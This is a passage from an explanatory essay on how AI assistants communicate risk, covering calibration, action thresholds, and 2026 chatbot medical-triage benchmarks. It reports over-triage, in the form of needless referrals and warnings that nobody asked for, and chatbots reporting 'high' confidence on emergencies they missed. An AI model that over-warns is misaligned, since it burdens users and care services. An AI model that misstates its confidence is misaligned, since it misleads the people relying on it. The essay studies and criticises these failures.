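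Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibration more directly. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. The advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 points when its confidence was too high, and 6.5 points when its confidence was too low.

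People who saw the inflated scores adopted more of the AI's advice than people who saw accurate ones (70 percent against 57 percent), but they improved less because they also accepted more wrong advice. This is a reason for caution about Nizri and colleagues' result, since following a system more closely can lead to worse decisions.

Only 26 percent of the people who saw inflated scores realised they were too high. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were accurate, too high or too low, and showed them how often the AI was right. Most people then recognised inaccurate scores, and those with an overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected its correct advice more often, so their results didn't improve significantly. A developer who adjusted probabilities for the listener might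 face the same problem, because few users would notice a hidden adjustment, and announcing it could make them doubt good advice.

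## Advice where a rare outcome would be disastrous

A reader can understand an accurate probability and still not know what to do about it. Whether a 1 percent risk is worth taking depends on what could go wrong and what avoiding the risk would require.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C, whether or not it proves necessary, and completely prevents a loss of L. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, going without the precaution has an expected cost of pL. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

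$$pL > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. A precaution that prevents only half of the losses has a threshold twice as high.

The forager can avoid the risk by throwing the mushroom away. If dying is as bad as losing 100,000 meals, the forager should do this whenever the chance of fatal poisoning is above about 1 in 100,000. An assistant that is 99% sure the mushroom is edible leaves a 1% chance that it is poisonous. If the poison were always fatal, eating the mushroom would mean an expected loss of 1,000 meals to gain one, so 99% confidence that it is edible is a reason not to eat it.

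The meal is still too risky even though most poisonings aren't fatal. In the French figures, about 1 in 450 people with symptoms died. At that rate, a 1 percent chance of poison means about a 1 in 45,000 chance of death, which is more than twice the threshold of 1 in 100,000, even without counting nonfatal illness. Treating a death as 100,000 times as bad as a lost meal isn't excessive. At $20 a meal, it implies a value of $2 million for a life, while US government agencies use more than $10 million.

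If the worst outcome were an upset stomach as bad as losing 20 meals, eating would be worthwhile at any risk below 5 percent, and the same "99% sure" would be a reason to eat. The forager can't tell from the likelihood alone which case applies, so the assistant also has to state the consequence and recommend an action.

The best action is often an easy check. Suppose showing the mushroom to an expert is a tenth as bad as going without the meal, and the expert never approves a deadly one. Checking is then better than eating the mushroom straight away if the chance that it is deadly is above 1 in a million, and better than throwing it away if that chance is below 90 percent. Almost any estimate the assistant could give therefore leads to the same advice. Even an expert who approved 1 in 1,000 deadly mushrooms would reduce a 1 percent risk to about 1 in 100,000.

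A good reply might therefore be: "This is probably a parasol mushroom, but some lookalikes cause fatal liver failure, and I can't rule them out from a photo. Don't eat it unless an expert has examined it in person."

### Small risks over many answers

A fatal error in 1 of every 10,000 answers sounds rare to the person asking. Over 10 million answers, it means about 1,000 cases.

Scale doesn't change the action threshold for any one user, because the total burden of a precaution grows with the number of users, just as the total losses do. If a warning takes 10 seconds to read, 10 million users spend about 28,000 hours reading it. If it prevents a tenth of the 1,000 fatal errors from killing anyone, it saves a life for about every 280 hours of reading, which is well worth it. But if only 1 answer in a billion contained a fatal error, saving a life would take about 28 million hours of reading,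 or some 40 lifetimes, so the warning would use up more life than it saved.

The number of people using a model matters more for the developer, who can fix an error once for everyone. It also makes shared errors more dangerous, because a model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the question, while a doctor who is mistaken about a drug endangers only their own patients.

About 40 million US adults use ChatGPT for health advice each day, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, which cites OpenAI. If each received one answer, a fatal error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 4,000 fatal errors a day. Somebody would surely have noticed that many, so the true rate is probably much lower. But a rate of 1 in 10 million would still produce four a day. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million test answers without a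 fatal error to support a claim that low. Developers therefore need reports of harm from real use as well as tests.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. On 31 March, the day after a tremor of about magnitude 4, the government's Major Risks Commission met there. The seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term, though nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said in a television interview recorded before the meeting that there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine.

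At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Some bereaved residents said their families traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but stayed inside this time because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case concerned how they had assessed the risk and what residents had heard about it, although news reports often said that the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

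The claim about energy was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as nearly 3,000 of magnitude 4, so a few months of small tremors could not have made the area safe. But "unlikely" was accurate. An international commission that Italy convened after the disaster reported that clusters of tremors can raise the short-term chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more, yet usually leave it below 1 percent a day.

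Suppose a city has one destructive earthquake every 250 years. The chance on an ordinary night is about 1 in 90,000, and a hundredfold increase raises it to about 1 in 900. Residents need to hear both the absolute risk and how much it has risen, because "unlikely" describes either night and "a hundred times more likely than usual" doesn't tell them that the chance is still small. They also need to hear what they can do about it.

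The action threshold also depends on the house. If the earthquake would kill 1 resident in 230, roughly as in L'Aquila, the average resident's risk of dying that night is about 1 in 200,000. If a death is again as bad as losing 100,000 meals, avoiding that risk is worth about half a meal, and many people would rather lose half a meal than spend a cold night in a car. In a fragile stone house where 1 resident in 10 would die, the risk is about 1 in 9,000, and avoiding it is worth 11 meals. On these figures, it would be sensible for people in the weakest buildings to sleep elsewhere, but evacuating the whole city would be much harder to justify.

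Giving people a relative risk without the absolute risk can also cause harm. In 1995, British officials warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The absolute risk rose from roughly 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and a common estimate is that about 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales.

### Missed emergencies and needless alarm

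Like the tremors, medical symptoms often make a rare emergency many times more likely without making it probable. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is recommending more urgent care than they need.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers tested each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". In 33 of 64 clear emergencies (52 percent), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended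 more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 nonurgent cases (65 percent), though usually by only one level, and it sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 64 emergencies came from only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the 128 responses understated the urgency. The system evidently recognised textbook emergencies but did badly when the danger depended on how the illness might develop.

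Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reply that much of the 52 percent comes from the format of the test. They gave the basic versions of the same 60 descriptions to six general-purpose models. On the four emergency descriptions, under-triage was 17 percent with the original prompt. It was 50 percent when they rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21 percent when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same rewritten messages.

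The free answers were better than the 50 percent suggests. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders scored that as "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that it handles emergencies well. But their results are a good reason not to read 52 percent as the share of emergencies it misses in ordinary use. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers for them also didn't consider the asthma case a clear emergency.

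Two other benchmarks give lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 answers per model to respiratory questions, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers 90 answers per chatbot.

| Subject | System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% (8% of high-risk cases) | 5.3% |
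| Respiratory | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% (16%) | 6.7% |
| Respiratory | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% (22%) | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In both benchmarks, the systems that missed more serious cases also raised more needless alarms, so caution alone can't explain the differences between them.

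Tests of AI advice on rare but serious conditions are small. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital, including a blood clot in the lung and an ectopic pregnancy. The symptom checker recommended a call from a nurse for one of the five, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. Both chatbots recommended more urgent care than necessary for a kidney infection. Five successes out of five are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45 percent.

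The confidence a model reports may not help users spot a missed emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 percent of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. But in *ELICITED* (2026), the newer models GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient, though some other models didn't.

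### Thresholds that nobody chose

A model can judge a patient's risk well and still give bad advice if it applies the wrong threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two by asking models for the probability that each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' patients needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. If F is the cost of a needless referral and M the cost of a missed emergency, a model should refer the patient when

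$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

This is the same rule as C/L, where M is only the extra harm of not referring someone who needed it. If missing an emergency does ten times as much harm as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency.

The models ranked patients by risk very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but their default recommendations differed much more. ChatGPT Health caught about 48 percent of the emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. The other models caught 94 to 100 percent, with false alarm rates of 12 to 28 percent. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the unstated priorities behind each system's advice.

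Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a needless referral. When the ratio was 5 or 10 to 1, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies than the service had, without more needless referrals. A lower threshold for referral can't explain this alone, because it would normally increase needless referrals too. They acknowledge that the service also caught fewer emergencies than the model's probability estimates should have allowed. They couldn't reproduce the service's exact configuration, so the comparison is only approximate.

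Stating a ratio is less dependable when the stakes are extreme. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at ratios such as 100 to 1. The mushroom case needs a ratio of about 100,000 to 1, a thousand times the highest that Yamin and colleagues tested.

They also suggest that a hospital could use a modest sample of cases reviewed by its doctors to set a model's probability threshold for referral. This would correct for poor calibration, which most of the models showed. It would work for a threshold of 1 in 11 but not 1 in 100,000, because a modest sample would contain no cases near that level.

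### Safety-netting

Doctors often send a patient home knowing there is a small chance of something serious. They tell the patient which signs to watch for and what to do if those signs appear. The British doctor Roger Neighbour named this practice *safety-netting* in 1987. He advised doctors to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

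Safety-netting prepares patients to act when new symptoms change a probability. Suppose a feverish child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meningitis, and the parents would go to hospital if the chance were above 1 in 100. If a rash that doesn't fade under pressure is 50 times as common in children with meningitis as in other feverish children, its appearance raises the chance to about 1 in 21, well above the parents' threshold. The parents don't need to do this arithmetic if they are told in advance, "It's probably a virus, but go to hospital at once if you see a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass against it."

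Models already do something similar when they can answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected free-text answers, and by a keyword count, 60 percent of them made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or watch for. Their reviewing doctor rated 20 of 23 answers safe in a sample weighted towards difficult cases. An app that accepts only a triage letter would discard these conditions, just as an app that accepts only a list of mushroom names discards the warnings.

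AI systems often give incomplete safety-netting, which is advice on when and how to seek further help. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, assessors found complete safety-netting in 73 percent of the relevant ChatGPT answers, 63 percent of Gemini's and 50 percent of Doubao's. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is too vague. A useful reply includes the warning sign, how quickly to act, where to go, and what to do if the patient can't check for the sign, as the ketoacidosis answers did.

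Safety-netting works only if the warning sign comes early enough to act on, so it doesn't make it safe to test a mushroom by eating it. Death cap poisoning usually causes no symptoms for at least six hours. Vomiting and diarrhoea follow, and then the patient may seem to recover while the liver fails. "Get help if you feel ill" would therefore be dangerous advice for someone who has already eaten a doubtful mushroom. The assistant should tell them to ring a poison centre now, even if they feel well, and to keep any leftovers for identification.

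### The cost of warning too often

A low threshold for action produces many false alarms. If people should act on a risk of 1 in 1,000, then no disaster will follow about 999 of every 1,000 warnings issued at that level, even if the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Users may conclude from experience that the warnings are worthless. Clinicians respond similarly to software warnings, and in a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts.

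Needless visits also take up care that someone else may need, as the French poison centres' busy phone lines illustrate. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked directly to triage telephone callers over-triaged up to 44 percent of cases in the full set. On a smaller set, they over-triaged up to 50 percent, while a system that made the model follow the guidelines nurses use over-triaged at most 2 percent. Under-triage stayed low, so a better method can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. Rewording the prompt may help less. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), prompting improved results broadly, but over-triage remained high in several specialties.

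Tests can understate how many needless referrals caution causes, because so many of their cases are emergencies. Suppose a cautious system catches 97 percent of emergencies and needlessly refers 20 percent of other patients, while a less cautious one catches 48 percent and needlessly refers 10 percent. The table shows the results of each system for 10,000 patients.

| Share who are emergencies | Extra emergencies caught by the cautious system | Extra needless referrals | Needless referrals per extra emergency |
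|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, as in the main triage test | 539 | 890 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 49 | 990 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 999 | about 200 |

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the cautious system is clearly better in the first row and worse in the other two. If it is 100 times as bad, the cautious system is also better in the second row. Someone choosing between the systems therefore needs to know how common emergencies are among the actual users, as well as the two error rates.

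Warnings can also appear in the wrong places. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. It showed its crisis-line banner for only four, and less reliably when the patient had identified a method of suicide than when they had not. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description included only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Showing the banner to everyone would fix the omissions, but people would learn to scroll past it. A low threshold is still right in this case, because a false alarm does very little harm and a miss could lead to a death.

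For most other subjects, an assistant should interrupt the user with a warning only if it could change what the user does. For example, it should warn a user who has just mentioned two medicines that are dangerous to take together, but a notice under every answer that "AI can make mistakes" rarely changes what anyone does. The assistant can leave out a remote risk that wouldn't affect the user's actions, or put it lower in the reply, as long as the main answer doesn't imply that there is no risk.

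### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution does the same for its Claude models. Both call for honesty about uncertainty and warn in some form against needless qualifications.

The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and to mention possible side effects of their advice that a user might not expect. If there were many, models were to summarise the main ones first and give the rest on request, which sensibly keeps the important warning visible. It also told them to avoid "excessive qualifications" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, so this was not a general rule against medical caveats.

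In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). On 29 October it reorganised the whole document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of these values, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

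OpenAI's new Model Spec limits how far a model should press its advice. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model can raise consequences the user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat a decision the user might eventually make as one they have already made. For the forager, this means explaining that a mistake could be fatal, recommending a check, and leaving the choice to them. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

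Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It addresses unnecessary warnings more directly than the 2025 Spec, listing needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms among the familiar failures of over-caution. It also says that when a life is at risk, Claude should at least point users to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever instructions a business gives it.

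The constitution also comes close to stating an action threshold. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for the whole group. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. This concerns deliberate misuse, but the same reasoning applies to accidents. If 1 in 10,000 foragers who send a similar photograph is holding a deadly mushroom, the best policy is to tell all of them to have their mushrooms checked.

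These rules describe intentions, and practice may differ. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". General principles also leave the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms to the model's judgement. Yamin and colleagues recommend that, when nobody has specified this trade-off, a system either ask about it or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. Publishing the default would let doctors and patients debate the trade-off directly instead of inferring it from the model's advice.
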